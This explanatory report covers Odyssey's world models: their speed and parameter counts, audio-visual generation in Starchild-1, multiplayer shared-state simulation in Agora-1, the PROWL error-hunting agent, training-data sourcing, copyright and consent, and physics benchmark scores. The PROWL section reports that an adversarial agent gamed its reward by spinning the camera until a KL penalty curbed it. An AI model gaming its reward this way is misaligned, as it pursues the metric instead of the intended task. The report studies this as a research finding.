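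Odyssey's models after Odyssey-1 took slightly longer to produce each frame, which Odyssey appears to have accepted in return for more general models. The figure for Odyssey-2 Pro comes from *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026), while Odyssey's developer documentation gives 50 milliseconds for the same model. Odyssey-2 Pro was close in speed to Genie 3, a competing world model from Google, a much larger company. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second in 720p, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

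Frame rate does not measure how quickly the model reacts to a user. If Odyssey-2 Pro compressed four frames into each latent, as the research model does, it could accept a new command only every 0.18 seconds. Odyssey published the time from key press to picture for Odyssey-1, but for Odyssey-2 and Odyssey-2 Pro it has published only the time between frames.

Odyssey-2 Max had to run a network three times the size in about the same time. Its designers estimated from the start how fast the intended chips could run it, based on the chips' speed at arithmetic and moving data, and chose a design that would run fast enough. Fewer denoising steps would also have helped, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from better hardware without knowing how many steps each model uses.

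Odyssey has not published the number of parameters either. Air Street Press reported that Hawke said in his June talk that going from one billion to fifteen billion parameters improves results. If Odyssey-2 Max had fifteen billion, Odyssey-2 Pro had about five billion. The fifteen billion figure would be consistent with the 14 billion that *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026) gives for Odyssey-3.

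Odyssey has also not disclosed the amount of training data, but the published ratios allow a rough comparison. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of video processed. Odyssey-2 Max used ten times the computation of Odyssey-2 Pro and has three times the parameters, which suggests that it processed about 3.3 times as much video, counting repeats. The true ratio may be lower because long training sequences need extra computation for attention.

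## How do the models add sound, several players and self-testing?

Odyssey-2 Max generates silent video for one user at a time, and it learned from a fixed collection of recordings. In May 2026, Odyssey presented three research systems, each addressing one of these limits. Starchild-1 generates sound together with the picture. Agora-1 lets up to four people play in one simulation. PROWL, the research project behind the Minecraft model, sends an agent to look for a world model's errors and then trains the model on them. Cameron cited all three when he announced the funding, but they are experiments. Even Air Street Press, whose parent firm invested in Odyssey, wrote that none of them was a product.

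### Starchild-1 and the two clocks

Starchild-1 began as Ovi, a generator that produces a whole clip and its soundtrack at once. Odyssey made it causal, so that a user could type, speak or act while the scene was running. At its maximum of 24 frames a second, each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds. People speak roughly 12 phonemes (the separate sounds that make up words) a second, or one every 83 milliseconds. Hawke was probably comparing these figures when he said in his June talk, as reported by Air Street Press, that one predicted video frame spans only "half a phoneme" of sound.

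A speaker's lips hardly move in 42 milliseconds, but the A above middle C vibrates the air about 18 times in that period. Sound therefore needs much finer time steps than the picture does. It also needs memory across frames, because a model that produces the first half of a "b" in one frame has to finish the same "b" in the next. A small mismatch between the two halves can be heard as a click, while a similar jump in the picture would go unnoticed.

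Odyssey solved this by changing the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier frames. A single cache that advanced once per frame would have sound entries that were too coarse or more picture entries than it needed. Starchild-1 uses what Cameron calls an asynchronous KV cache, which lets sound and picture each advance at their own rate. His announcement does not explain how this works, but *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) describes a similar mechanism. The model in that paper keeps separate histories for video and audio and uses both to generate each new piece of picture and sound. To limit the size of the cache, it permanently keeps some entries from the start and discards the oldest of the rest as new ones arrive.

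The two histories have to stay aligned. If a cup hits the floor in the picture, the crash has to begin at that moment, so the part of the network that generates sound must find the right picture entry. The connection also lets errors spread. A blurred mouth can lead to slurred speech, which then affects how the model draws the mouth next. Cameron calls this one of the main difficulties of long rollouts, and according to Air Street Press, the team acknowledges that both the look of a scene and its sound still drift over time.

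People outside Odyssey could not easily check how well Starchild-1 works. The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* reported that the model had no public demo, only video samples and a technical paper. There was also no standard test of interactive sound and video for comparing it with other models.

Cameron introduced Starchild-1 as "the world's first multimodal world model". That claim is too broad, because *Audio-Visual World Models* (December 2025) had already predicted future sound and images from an agent's actions. In the post about the funding round, Cameron called it the first *real-time* multimodal world model, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. The closest earlier work is *OmniForcing* (March 2026), which turned LTX-2, a clip generator with 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for sound, into a model that streams both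 in real time. But the researchers compared it with systems that generate video with sound from a written description, and did not test whether a user could intervene. Runway's GWM-1 models also respond in real time, and one of them generates talking characters with lip-synced speech, according to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, but separate networks could generate the voice and the face.

Starchild-1 may therefore have been the first model to generate sound and picture together in real time while taking continuous user input in general scenes. The lead was short, because by August *EchoWM* (2026) had introduced an open model that generated speech, music and background noise together with video.

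### One world for several players

Giving each player a separate copy of a model like Odyssey-2 Max would not produce a multiplayer game. With two players, the copies would together calculate

p(view¹ | history¹, action¹) × p(view² | history², action²),

where each history contains only what that player has seen and done. *OverSeer* (2026) points out that nothing in such a product makes the views agree where they overlap. Suppose Player 1 fires at Player 2, who steps to the left. The first model may show a hit because shots at that distance usually hit, while the second shows a miss because sidestepping usually works. Both videos look plausible, but they show different events.

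Agora-1 avoids this with two networks. The first, a learned simulator, updates a single shared state from everybody's actions. The second, a learned renderer, draws that state from each player's position:

1. next state ~ p(next state | state, action¹, action², action³, action⁴)
2. viewⁱ ~ p(viewⁱ | next state, camera of player i)

The symbol ~ means the model draws a sample from the distribution. Odyssey has described this split in words, and the formulas give its general form.

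In the shooting example, the state might record that Player 2 has 15 points of health left and is standing in a doorway. The simulator receives this state, the shot and the sidestep together. It predicts that Player 2 has moved a little but is still in the line of fire, and reduces the health to zero. The renderer draws the players' screens only after this update. On Player 1's screen, a figure falls in the doorway. On Player 2's screen, the view tips over and the round ends. Both screens show the same result because the simulator computed it once for all players. If Player 3 was behind a wall, their screen doesn't show the hit, but the state still contains the result.

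The players' pictures can still differ in anything the state leaves out. The state in Agora-1 covers each player's health, position and some other properties, and *Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) calls the state model "relatively simple". If the state doesn't record bullet holes, for example, the renderer could draw one on a wall in Player 1's picture and leave the same wall smooth in Player 2's.

*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a shared state helps. It compares a design that closely resembles Agora-1's with other designs on a multiplayer version of the game Snake. On a scale where 0 means that simultaneous views never disagree, the shared-state model scored 0.000. Separate predictors for each player scored 1.000, and MultiWorld, a published model that generates all the views jointly, scored 0.984. But views that agree can still be wrong, because an error in the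 shared state, such as a hit recorded as a miss, appears in every player's view. On recognising game events, the shared-state model scored 0.552 out of 1, hardly better than the 0.542 of the separate predictors.

This design required Odyssey to train the simulator on the internal state of GoldenEye, the 1997 Nintendo shooter, including numbers that ordinary video does not contain. That conflicts with the company's main idea of learning from video of anything. A warehouse with four robots, for example, has no file listing the position and condition of every object. Cameron says that Odyssey wants to bring shared simulation to its general models without losing their open-endedness, but Agora-1 does not do this. *WorldCast* (2026) comes closer with a network that estimates each player's position and the depth of the scene from generated video and the player's controls, but its training still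 required recorded positions and a map.

### The GoldenEye match of 12 June

Hawke demonstrated Agora-1 live at Air Street's conference in London on 12 June 2026, five days before Odyssey announced the round. Audience members scanned a QR code with their phones and played a GoldenEye deathmatch, with Agora-1 generating every frame. The model ran on Nvidia H100 accelerators that were "probably in Spain", and Air Street Press reported that a single H100 ran the game.

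The match showed that the system worked outside the laboratory, with players who had not rehearsed and a server that may have been in another country. The evidence for this comes partly from an investor that also organised the event, but Odyssey had already put Agora-1 on its website in May for anyone to try. The Decoder described the setting in that version as "a simple level".

Air Street Press gave no frame rate, delay or length for the match, and did not report how often the players' screens were inconsistent with each other. A deathmatch in a small level is an easy case for this design, since the simulator had been trained on that game and the players met often. Cameron says that moving or changing objects in the state can produce new levels, but those levels keep GoldenEye's rules. The demonstration did not test a different game, let alone a scene that the model knew only from video.

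Odyssey's researchers were more cautious than the event suggested. On the day of the match, *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026) listed keeping a world consistent "when players lose sight of one another" among the unsolved problems. Cameron had named the same problem in May as a weakness of two earlier systems, Multiverse and Solaris. It is still a serious problem for the field. In the 495 Minecraft cases of *MultiWorldBench* (2026), from October, neither Solaris nor the newer model Gamma-World scored above 8 out of 100 on keeping the state of the world intact over time. The benchmark did not include Agora-1.

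According to Air Street Press, Hawke told the audience that people had said multiplayer world models "weren't possible", though several existed by then. In the announcement, Cameron first writes that world models had been limited to one active participant, but a few paragraphs later describes Multiverse, Solaris and MultiGen. Multiverse joined the players' views into one split screen. Solaris placed all the players in one long sequence, which takes more and more computation as players join because the network has more patches to compare.

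*MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct precedent for Agora-1. It demonstrated real-time multiplayer Doom in March, with a shared memory that held the map and the players' positions. In its example, one player shoots the other, who disappears from this memory and later returns. MultiGen has one module for generating pictures and another for updating positions, but the second relies on intermediate results from the first, so Air Street Press was only partly right that it does not separate simulation from rendering. Agora-1 separates the two more cleanly, and its simulator learned more of the game's rules. *MultiWorld* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had also covered both multiplayer games and groups of robots by April. This earlier work supports The Decoder's description of Agora-1 as "one of the first" rather than Odyssey's suggestion that it was the first.

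### How PROWL looks for errors

Recordings of people playing a game contain a lot of walking but few moves such as jumping sideways while turning round. A world model trained on them is least accurate in the situations that appear least often. PROWL uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to find these situations, with the world model's error as the reward.

Air Street Press wrote that the agent plays in a learned version of Minecraft. In fact it plays the real game, through a research version called MineRL, and the method depends on this. The world model receives the opening of the agent's session and the list of its actions, and predicts the next second or so of video. Güzel and colleagues can then measure the error because the real game shows what should have happened. They give each stretch of play, written τ, the score

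score(τ) = z(E_latent) + λ z(E_motion) + ΔE_latent

- E_latent is the average difference between the predicted latents and those of the real game.
- E_motion is the average difference in how far, and in which direction, each pixel moves from one frame to the next.
- z( ) expresses an error as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the stored examples.
- λ sets the weight of the motion error, and the researchers tried values from 0.05 to 0.25.
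- ΔE_latent is the change in the latent error since the last time the researchers scored that example. It is negative if the model has improved.

The motion error catches cases where the player turns but the model's picture freezes. The latent error often misses them, because the frozen picture still has convincing grass and sky, so its latents are close to the real ones. In one test sequence with a lot of turning, the model scored nearly the same on the usual measures of appearance before and after PROWL, but its motion error was two to three times higher before PROWL than after.

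The curriculum comes from a store of the 256 highest-scoring examples. After every 24 rounds of play, the researchers train the world model on equal parts stored failures and original human recordings, so that it doesn't forget ordinary play. They adjust only the parameters that handle actions, about 280 million of the model's 1.3 billion. They then rescore every stored example. Examples the model now predicts well fall in the ranking, so the next round of training concentrates on those it still gets wrong.

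### Spinning the camera, and the KL penalty

An agent rewarded for every large prediction error can easily cheat by standing still and spinning the camera. Nearly every pixel then moves in every frame and new scenery keeps appearing, so the world model predicts poorly. Güzel and colleagues saw this when they constrained the agent too weakly. Late in training, it turned the camera about twice as fast as agents under stronger constraints. The world model could learn something from such footage, but it took the place of more useful situations.

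The constraint is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the agent's behaviour departs from that of a reference agent. The reference is VPT, an existing agent that learned Minecraft largely from videos of people playing. The adversarial agent starts as a copy of VPT and then learns to maximise

E[score(τ)] − c × E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

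Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, π_ref(a | s) is the same probability for the reference agent, and E is an average over the agent's play. The number c sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference agent turns the camera sharply 5% of the time. An agent that does so 10% of the time has a KL of about 0.02, while one that does so 90% of the time has a KL of about 2.4, more than a hundred times as much. The agent can therefore try slightly unusual behaviour with almost no penalty, but constant spinning is worthwhile only if it finds very large errors. The spinning returned when c was 0.5, but not when it was 1.0 or 1.5.

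The paper's appendix describes a different version of the procedure, in which the reward is only the latent error and the two agents swap places in the KL formula. In the example, the swap would make the penalty for constant spinning about 2.0, so both versions discourage it.

### How much PROWL improved the model

Any model may improve with more training, so Güzel and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with the unchanged reference agent in place of the one that searches for errors. The difference between the two results shows the effect of searching for errors.

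| Test | Measure (lower is better) | Before | Extra training with the reference agent | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human clips from three new tasks | Motion error, in pixels | 28.16 | 25.61 | 24.60 |
| Hardest tenth of those clips | Motion error, in pixels | 37.14 | 31.56 | 29.38 |
| Rollouts of 10.8 seconds, at frame 200 | Visual difference from the real game (LPIPS) | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 |

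On the new tasks, such as building a waterfall, PROWL reduced the motion error by 12.6%. About 70% of that reduction came from extra training with the reference agent, and hunting for errors lowered the remaining error by 3.9%. Hunting for errors helped more on the hardest clips (6.9%) and on a collection of failures that other adversarial agents had found (8.9%). In the long rollouts, PROWL reduced the motion error by 6.7%, while ordinary extra training did not reduce it. This result is the most useful for Odyssey because its models have to stay stable for minutes.

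The researchers ran each configuration only once, so part of these differences could be chance. They also used two configurations, one for the new tasks and a more tightly constrained one for the long rollouts, and chose each for the tests where they expected it to do well. The gains over the fair comparison were modest, at 4% to 9%, though Air Street Press called them "a clear lift" in the model's performance. *Introducing PROWL-1* (Hawke, 2026) shows more striking examples, including waterfalls that froze before and flow afterwards, but Odyssey selected these samples.

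Hawke also argued in June that almost nobody had used an agent to improve a world model, rather than a world model to improve an agent. The PROWL paper cites two projects from 2020, Plan2Explore and Ready Policy One, that sent agents to collect data where a model was uncertain. PROWL instead measures the model's actual error against the real game, and it uses a far larger model.

This need for a correct answer limits where Odyssey can use the method. In Minecraft, a computer can produce the true outcome of any action with little computation. Hawke suggests game engines, physics simulators and tests with real robots as other sources, but simulators have errors and robots are slow and expensive to run. Güzel and colleagues tested PROWL only in Minecraft, on a research model probably much smaller than Odyssey's main models.

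Odyssey plans to combine PROWL with Agora-1, so that an adversary creates difficult opponents and teammates inside a learned world. Guzel's essay of 12 June describes an early step in which five agents learned to group together and concentrate their fire in StarCraft II. The agents trained in the real game rather than in a world model.

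## Where does the training video come from?

When somebody plays Minecraft, software can save every key press alongside the picture, but ordinary video doesn't record the actions behind what it shows. A clip of a cup sliding off a table shows how the cup moved, but not how hard anybody pushed it or whether the push came from a hand just outside the frame. The training stage that teaches a model to respond to commands therefore needs recordings with known actions, which somebody has to produce on purpose and pay for.

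### Inferring the missing actions

Engineers can recover part of the record from the video itself. One common method trains two networks together. An encoder E compares two successive frames and reduces the difference to a short list of numbers, z, called a latent action. A decoder D receives the earlier frame and z, and tries to reconstruct the later frame:

z = E(xⁱ, xⁱ⁺¹)

x̂ⁱ⁺¹ = D(xⁱ, z)

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the error ‖xⁱ⁺¹ − x̂ⁱ⁺¹‖². If z were long enough, E could copy the whole later frame into it, so engineers keep z short enough that it has room only for what D could not have guessed. D often also receives a few earlier frames. D can predict without z that a falling cup will be slightly lower in the next frame. A hand suddenly catching the cup is much harder to predict, so z has to include the catch.

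*DreamDojo* describes a robot world model that learned in this way from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data from the robot they wanted to simulate. They needed this second step because a latent action has no fixed connection to the robot's controls. For example, video of people in a kitchen doesn't show which z corresponds to closing a robot's gripper by a certain number of millimetres. Latent actions also pick up everything else that was hard to predict, such as a shaking camera or a stranger walking past.

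Another method uses labelled recordings to train a network that labels other video. For VPT, the Minecraft agent that PROWL uses as its reference, paid players played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer the controls from the pictures, then labelled about 70,000 hours of video from the internet, roughly 35 times as much as the paid play. The network could look at later frames as well as earlier ones, and recognising a jump afterwards is much easier than deciding when to jump.

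This works less well outside games, where no short list of buttons covers what a person can do. *EgoExo-WM* instead treats the person's body movements as the actions. A camera on somebody's head often misses the body and hands, so the researchers recover the movements in 3D from video shot across the room, which captures them well. They also use the movements to generate the view the person would have had.

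With either method, a company needs less labelled data but still needs some. Popa reported that even Odyssey-3 learned to work robot arms only after tens of hours of demonstrations.

### The camera pack

Odyssey first filmed its own training video in the real world. The device Cameron presented in November 2024 was a computer in a backpack, built by the camera maker Mosaic. It weighed 25 pounds (about 11 kg) and had six cameras, two lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and a sensor that tracked the pack's movement. It captured its surroundings, including depth, in 360 degrees at 13.5K resolution.

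The founders knew from their work on self-driving cars how much data a car covered in sensors can collect on a busy street. But cars are limited to roads, and Odyssey wanted to generate forests, caves, beaches, glaciers and the insides of notable buildings. A person on foot can reach most of these places and choose the camera angles. Odyssey began collecting in California and planned to expand to other states and countries.

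Collecting video on foot was slow. Odyssey's job advertisement for a *Data Collection Specialist* asked for someone who could walk five to six hours a day with the pack on and had access to a car to reach a new place each day. At five days a week and 50 weeks a year, one walker would record 1,250 to 1,500 hours. Matching the 44,000 hours used for *DreamDojo* in one year would take about 30 to 35 full-time walkers.

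The pack suited Odyssey's plans at the time. C# Corner's *Odyssey Develops AI for Realistic 3D Worlds* reported that Explorer, its system for producing 3D scenes, learned from these captures. The pack's motion sensor also recorded one kind of action, the movement of the viewpoint. But somebody walking through a redwood forest records little cause and effect, since hardly anything there falls, breaks or reacts.

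Odyssey may have used the same footage for Odyssey-1, whose second stage of training focused on a few places with "dense coverage", but the company has not said so. Cameron did not mention the packs in the lists of sources he gave in 2026.

### Internet video

Cameron described Odyssey's data as a pyramid in *World Models: a trillion dollar opportunity* (2026), an interview with Rana el Kaliouby, who is also an investor in the company. Internet video forms the base. The next layers are data that Odyssey buys, first from robots of many shapes and then from games. The top layer is video made to order for a single application. Cameron gave the hypothetical example of paying a doctor to talk about a certain subject on camera.

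The base needs no filming and grows every day. In June, Hawke said the reason for starting with visual data was that it is "by far the highest volume", according to Air Street Press. Odyssey still has to choose what to keep. Cameron does not want a model that drives a real car to copy people playing *Grand Theft Auto*, but thinks it needs examples of what not to do. He treats the balance as an experiment, in which Odyssey changes the mixture, trains a model, measures the result and looks for more of whatever data helped.

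Internet video is also less suitable for training long simulations because most people edit what they upload. Cameron's example of the overflowing bath calls for long, unbroken recordings, but a home-renovation video will cut from the running tap to the full bath, leaving out the process the model is supposed to learn. Dashcam footage and unedited livestreams are better, but they cover a narrower range of situations.

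### Workers, simulators and players

Unedited recordings of people at work fill some of these gaps. In the December 2026 remarks that 송 reported, Cameron said that Odyssey combines internet video, physics simulation and licensed recordings by workers who wear cameras. Most of the companies that supply these recordings have appeared in the past year or so. Cameron admitted that the practice sounds dystopian.

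In the earlier interview Cameron was more enthusiastic, saying that marketplaces would now quickly find and sell almost any data, including footage of people assembling and dismantling things on factory lines in many countries, cleaning, and stocking shelves. Without these suppliers, he said, Odyssey would have had to make "a major investment" of its own. In 2024 Odyssey considered collecting its own data one of its strengths, but it no longer seems to think it must do so.

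A first-person recording shows the hands close up and follows a task from start to finish, but it also has biases. Von Csefalvay argues in *The view from Skeleton Coast* that collections of this kind show which tasks are easy to film, rather than how people perform tasks. He considers the variety in footage of two thousand people in two hundred settings superficial. The objection is serious for Odyssey because customers will want robots to cope with awkward cases that nobody thought to commission footage of. Internet video may partly compensate, since the people who uploaded it had other purposes.

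In a physics simulation, the computer knows the exact force on every object, so every frame has an exact record of the action. Engineers can also repeat a fall a thousand times, changing the push slightly each time. But a model trained on simulation will also learn the simulation's errors, which tend to be worst with cloth, liquids and crowds. In 2024 Cameron wrote that synthetic data "doesn't come close" to observations of real people. Simulation may still be useful for the narrower purpose of teaching a model how actions relate to their effects, after real video has taught it what the world looks like.

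Games also give exact controls, and they add human opponents and teammates. Companies now pay people to play so that they can sell the recordings. When Odyssey introduced Odyssey-1, Cameron criticised models that learned from Minecraft and Quake because simple physics and a short list of moves put "a low, known ceiling" on what they could do. But a year later he valued game data for the interactions it contains. The two views are compatible if games make up a small part of the training data, but Odyssey has not published the proportions.

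### How much video?

Odyssey has not disclosed how many hours of video it has used, how much came from each source, what it paid, or which licences it holds. The announcement of Odyssey-2 Max mentions only "large-scale video pretraining".

The two hints Odyssey has given about the amount of training data are hard to reconcile. Its documentation says that Odyssey-2 Pro learned from "decades of video data", while Cameron's essay of December 2025 refers to "trillions of observations". Thirty years of video at 25 frames per second is about 24 billion frames, and one trillion frames would run for nearly 1,300 years. Perhaps an "observation" is a small patch of a frame, or perhaps "decades" refers to when the videos were filmed rather than their total length. Neither phrase is precise enough to compare Odyssey's training data with a competitor's.

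Nvidia has been more open about quantities. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports Nvidia's figure of 20 trillion tokens of data for Cosmos 3, including 400 million real and synthetic videos, nearly a billion images, and action data from humans and robots. If the videos averaged ten seconds each, they would last about 127 years.

### Copyright

According to 송, Cameron also said in December that early models learned from video scraped (copied in bulk by software) from the internet, and that this practice is now the subject of lawsuits. He seems to have been talking about the whole field, so the remark does not establish how Odyssey obtained its own internet video.

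YouTubers filed some of those lawsuits. In January 2026, the people behind h3h3 Productions and two golf channels filed a proposed class action against Snap. They had already sued Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. They allege that the companies bypassed YouTube's technical barriers to downloading and used the videos to train commercial AI. Odyssey is not a defendant in these cases, but Nvidia, one of its shareholders, is.

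A case about books suggests how courts might treat the source of training video. The law column *데이터, 어디서 가져왔느냐가 침해 가른다* (정, 2026) recounts that a US federal court ruled that training on lawfully acquired works was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The court considered separately the seven million books that the AI company Anthropic had taken from pirate sites, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The column concludes that liability depends on where the data came from. It lists the suits by Getty Images against an image generator and by *The New York Times* against OpenAI as still pending in October 2026.

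Anyone may watch a video on YouTube, but the terms of service forbid downloading it without permission. The YouTubers' choice of claim affects what damages they can seek. In the United States, fixed damages for copying are normally available only to owners who registered their work in time, which few YouTubers do. Damages for circumventing a technical barrier start at $200 for each act and generally don't require registration.

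Suppose a company had downloaded four million videos in this way, 1% of the number Nvidia gives for Cosmos 3. The minimum would be

4,000,000 × $200 = $800 million,

more than two and a half times Odyssey's whole round. This is close to a worst case. A court would have to agree that circumvention took place, count every download separately and let the owners sue as one group. There is also no public evidence that Odyssey did anything of the kind. But a much smaller award would still hurt a company with about 55 employees and one large round behind it, and a settlement on the scale of Anthropic's would exceed its valuation.

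An order to stop using the videos could be almost as expensive. Engineers have no reliable way to remove a video's influence from a trained network, so Odyssey might have to train the model again. It would also have to replace part of the cheapest layer of the pyramid with licensed video.

Bought data carries less risk if the seller had the rights to it. Buyers usually ask the supplier to guarantee those rights and cover any legal costs, but a marketplace that opened last year may not have the money to cover them. Game recordings need particular care because paying somebody to play a game does not buy any rights from its publisher. Odyssey trained Agora-1 on GoldenEye and has not announced a licence for the game.

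### The people in the recordings

A supplier's licence establishes who may use a recording, but not whether the people in it agreed. In one South Korean case that 정 describes, an advertising model had consented to a photo shoot, and the court held that using the pictures in media not covered by the contract required separate consent. Hollywood actors obtained a similar rule through their union. A studio that wants to make a digital copy of an actor must ask clearly, separately from the standard terms, and state the purpose.

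Workers who wear cameras rarely have that kind of bargaining power. Someone who agrees to record a shift may not realise that the footage could train robots for many buyers, including robots that do the same job. In *Paid to Disappear*, a September 2026 essay about gig workers who film their tasks, Rawveg likens the head-mounted camera to "a third eye". It may be difficult to refuse an employer's request, so European data-protection regulators doubt that employees' consent is usually valid.

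Suppliers have a reasonable defence if the workers agreed specifically to the recording, knew its purpose and received extra pay. That defence does not cover bystanders. A camera worn in a shop records customers, and one worn by a cleaner records somebody's home, including family photographs and post on the table. Blurring faces before the sale helps, but voices, tattoos and addresses can also identify people. Blurring also hides facial expressions, one of the things a world model is supposed to use to learn how people react to one another.

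Odyssey has not named its suppliers or published the terms they offer, so it is not known whether the workers in its recordings can withdraw their consent, or whether withdrawing it would affect a model already trained on those recordings.

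## How well do the models predict physics and control machines?

When investors agreed to the Series B in June, the main public evidence that Odyssey's models had learned physics was a table of test scores from April. Odyssey-2 Max scored 58.52 on the physics part of VBench 2, a test of generated video, compared with 49.67 for Odyssey-2 Pro. Results with robots and cars came in the autumn, with Odyssey-3.

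### The scores from April

The physics part of VBench 2 has four components. Mechanics includes whether a dropped cup falls, thermotics covers changes such as melting and boiling, and materials covers how substances behave when they mix or burn. Multi-view consistency measures whether a scene keeps its shape as the camera moves. For most of these, an AI model analyzes each clip and answers questions about it, such as whether the ice has melted. The test doesn't compare the clip with a recording of the same event, so the score shows only whether the event looks right.

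Cameron also gave scores on the physics part of PAI-Bench, a test aimed at physical AI.

| Model | Developer | VBench 2 physics | PAI-Bench physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-2 Max | Odyssey | 58.52 | 93.02 |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | Odyssey | 49.67 | 91.67 |
| Odyssey-2 | Odyssey | 48.58 | 89.50 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B | Nvidia | 44.92 | 93.50 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | Nvidia | 39.22 | 89.20 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | Nvidia | 35.61 | 91.70 |
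| LingBot-World-Fast | Robbyant | No score | 92.19 |

Odyssey-2 Max leads by a wide margin on VBench 2, but Nvidia's larger Cosmos-Predict2.5 is slightly ahead on PAI-Bench. Among the smaller models, Odyssey-2 Pro beats the two-billion-parameter Cosmos by 14 points on VBench 2 but ties with it on PAI-Bench. Since the results differ, at least one of the tests must be measuring something besides a general understanding of physics. PAI-Bench hardly separates the seven models, which all score within about four points of each other.

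Odyssey took some of the measurements itself and copied others from published papers. It left out video generators such as Sora and Veo because they are not interactive. That is reasonable for choosing a simulator, but the table cannot show whether Odyssey-2 Max predicts physics better than they do. In one caption, Odyssey still claims an advance over "leading world models and bidirectional video models", although it excluded the bidirectional models from the comparison.

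Cameron takes the rise from 49.67 to 58.52 as a sign that better physics emerges with scale. Odyssey-2 Max is about three times the size of Odyssey-2 Pro, but Odyssey also changed the data and the training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The earlier step from Odyssey-2 to the larger Odyssey-2 Pro added only 1.09 points. If the four components count equally, a rise of about 35 points in one of them could also account for the whole gain. If that component were multi-view consistency, the higher score would be little evidence that the model had become better at predicting how a cup falls.

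Cameron's post also reports "similar improvements" in the smoothness of motion and the consistency of subjects and backgrounds, but in the table all three scores are slightly lower than Odyssey-2 Pro's. Background consistency, for example, fell from 95.84 to 94.08. Image quality rose from 67.46 to 71.17.

An investor could reasonably conclude in June that Odyssey, with a few dozen employees, was competitive with Nvidia at generating plausible physical events in real time. The scores did not measure whether a robot could use the predictions.

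### Odyssey-3 and its action decoders

Odyssey launched Odyssey-3 on 8 October 2026, together with a research preview. Cameron calls its 14 billion parameters large for a world model but small next to the leading language models, which have trillions. 송 reports that Odyssey expects to make its models considerably bigger. According to 杨, the standard version balances physical accuracy against the cost of generating video, while the other, Odyssey-3 Pro, predicts physics better.

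Earlier Odyssey models took in commands and produced pictures. To control a machine, a system has to produce commands as well, so Odyssey adds a small action decoder for each type of machine. In general form,

action = D_m(W(recent views, task)),

where W is the large world model and D_m is the decoder for machine m. W turns the camera views into its internal numbers. D_m turns those numbers into joint angles for a robot arm, or steering and braking for a car. Engineers usually train such a decoder on demonstrations, adjusting it until its actions match what a human operator did in the same situation.

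To predict the next view of a gripper closing on a cup, W needs some internal record of where the cup is, how it is moving and whether the fingers will reach it. A controller needs much the same information. If W already contains it, a small decoder can learn to use it from a few hours of examples, whereas a network trained from scratch would also have to learn about cups and fingers.

Cameron describes the adaptation as "few-shot", meaning that the model needs only a few examples of a machine's camera angles and abilities. He hopes to reduce this to one example and eventually to none. The term is generous for now, since Odyssey's test in India used 20 hours of driving, or 1.8 million frames at 25 frames per second.

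### Continuing a real experiment

Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1 on the video-to-video track of Physics-IQ Verified, which Odyssey says is the highest score on that leaderboard. The test gives the model the start of a video of a real experiment, and software compares the continuation it generates with the real recording. A video that merely looks plausible is therefore less likely to score well on this test than on VBench 2.

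The Physics-IQ benchmark has 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. Researchers filmed each one twice from three viewpoints, which gives 396 videos (*StrucPhysVideo*, 2026). The Verified edition corrects ambiguous prompts and removes the effect of recorded movements that were not part of the experiment. It also instructs models not to invent new interactions (*Physics-IQ Verified*, 2026).

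The second filming is needed because even a real experiment never repeats exactly. The score is therefore relative to the natural variation:

score = 100 × (match between generated and real video) ÷ (match between two real videos).

If two recordings of a toppling block match each other at 0.80 on some scale, and the generated video matches them at 0.53, the score is 66. The actual calculation combines several measures of where, when and how much the picture changes. The model could have scored 66.1 by coming close on all the experiments, or by predicting some almost perfectly and failing at others, so the score is not the share of experiments it got right.

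The result also uses the best of eight attempts at each task, as Popa reports. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the best of eight is on average about seven points above a typical attempt, and Odyssey-3 Pro would score about 59 with one attempt. The five points are an assumption, but taking the best of eight is certain to raise the score. Someone who knows the right answer can pick the best of eight videos afterwards. A robot deciding how to grasp a cup can't check its predictions against what happens next, though it could use a second model to choose among them.

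Several rivals have published much lower scores on the same benchmark's image-to-video track, in which the model starts from a single still. *StrucPhysVideo* reached 45.5, the highest of 17 models in its September comparison. Two months earlier, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 for the model LingBot-Video and 39.5 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3. Starting from a few seconds of video is easier because the video shows, for example, how fast a ball is rolling, which a still does not. The gap between 45.5 and Odyssey's 66.1 therefore reflects an easier task and eight attempts as well as any advantage in Odyssey's model. The leaderboard on which Odyssey claims first place does include video-to-video models from Nvidia and Black Forest Labs.

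The wording of the prompt also affects the results. *StrucPhysVideo* gave two existing models captions that focused on the physics of the scene, and both scored higher. A model may be able to predict how a siphon behaves but fail to recognise one in the picture.

### WorldMark

In an evaluation that Odyssey ran itself, Odyssey-3 ranked first in three of the four categories of WorldMark, a test of interactive world models. It scored 77.2 in stylised first-person scenes, 79.0 in realistic third-person scenes and 76.3 in stylised third-person scenes. It did not rank first in realistic first-person scenes, according to Simplify's *Odyssey ML*, a company profile that reposts a newsletter's summary of the launch.

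The missing category, realistic first-person scenes, is the closest to Odyssey's market because a camera on a car or a robot's head records that kind of view. Third-person and stylised scenes are more typical of games.

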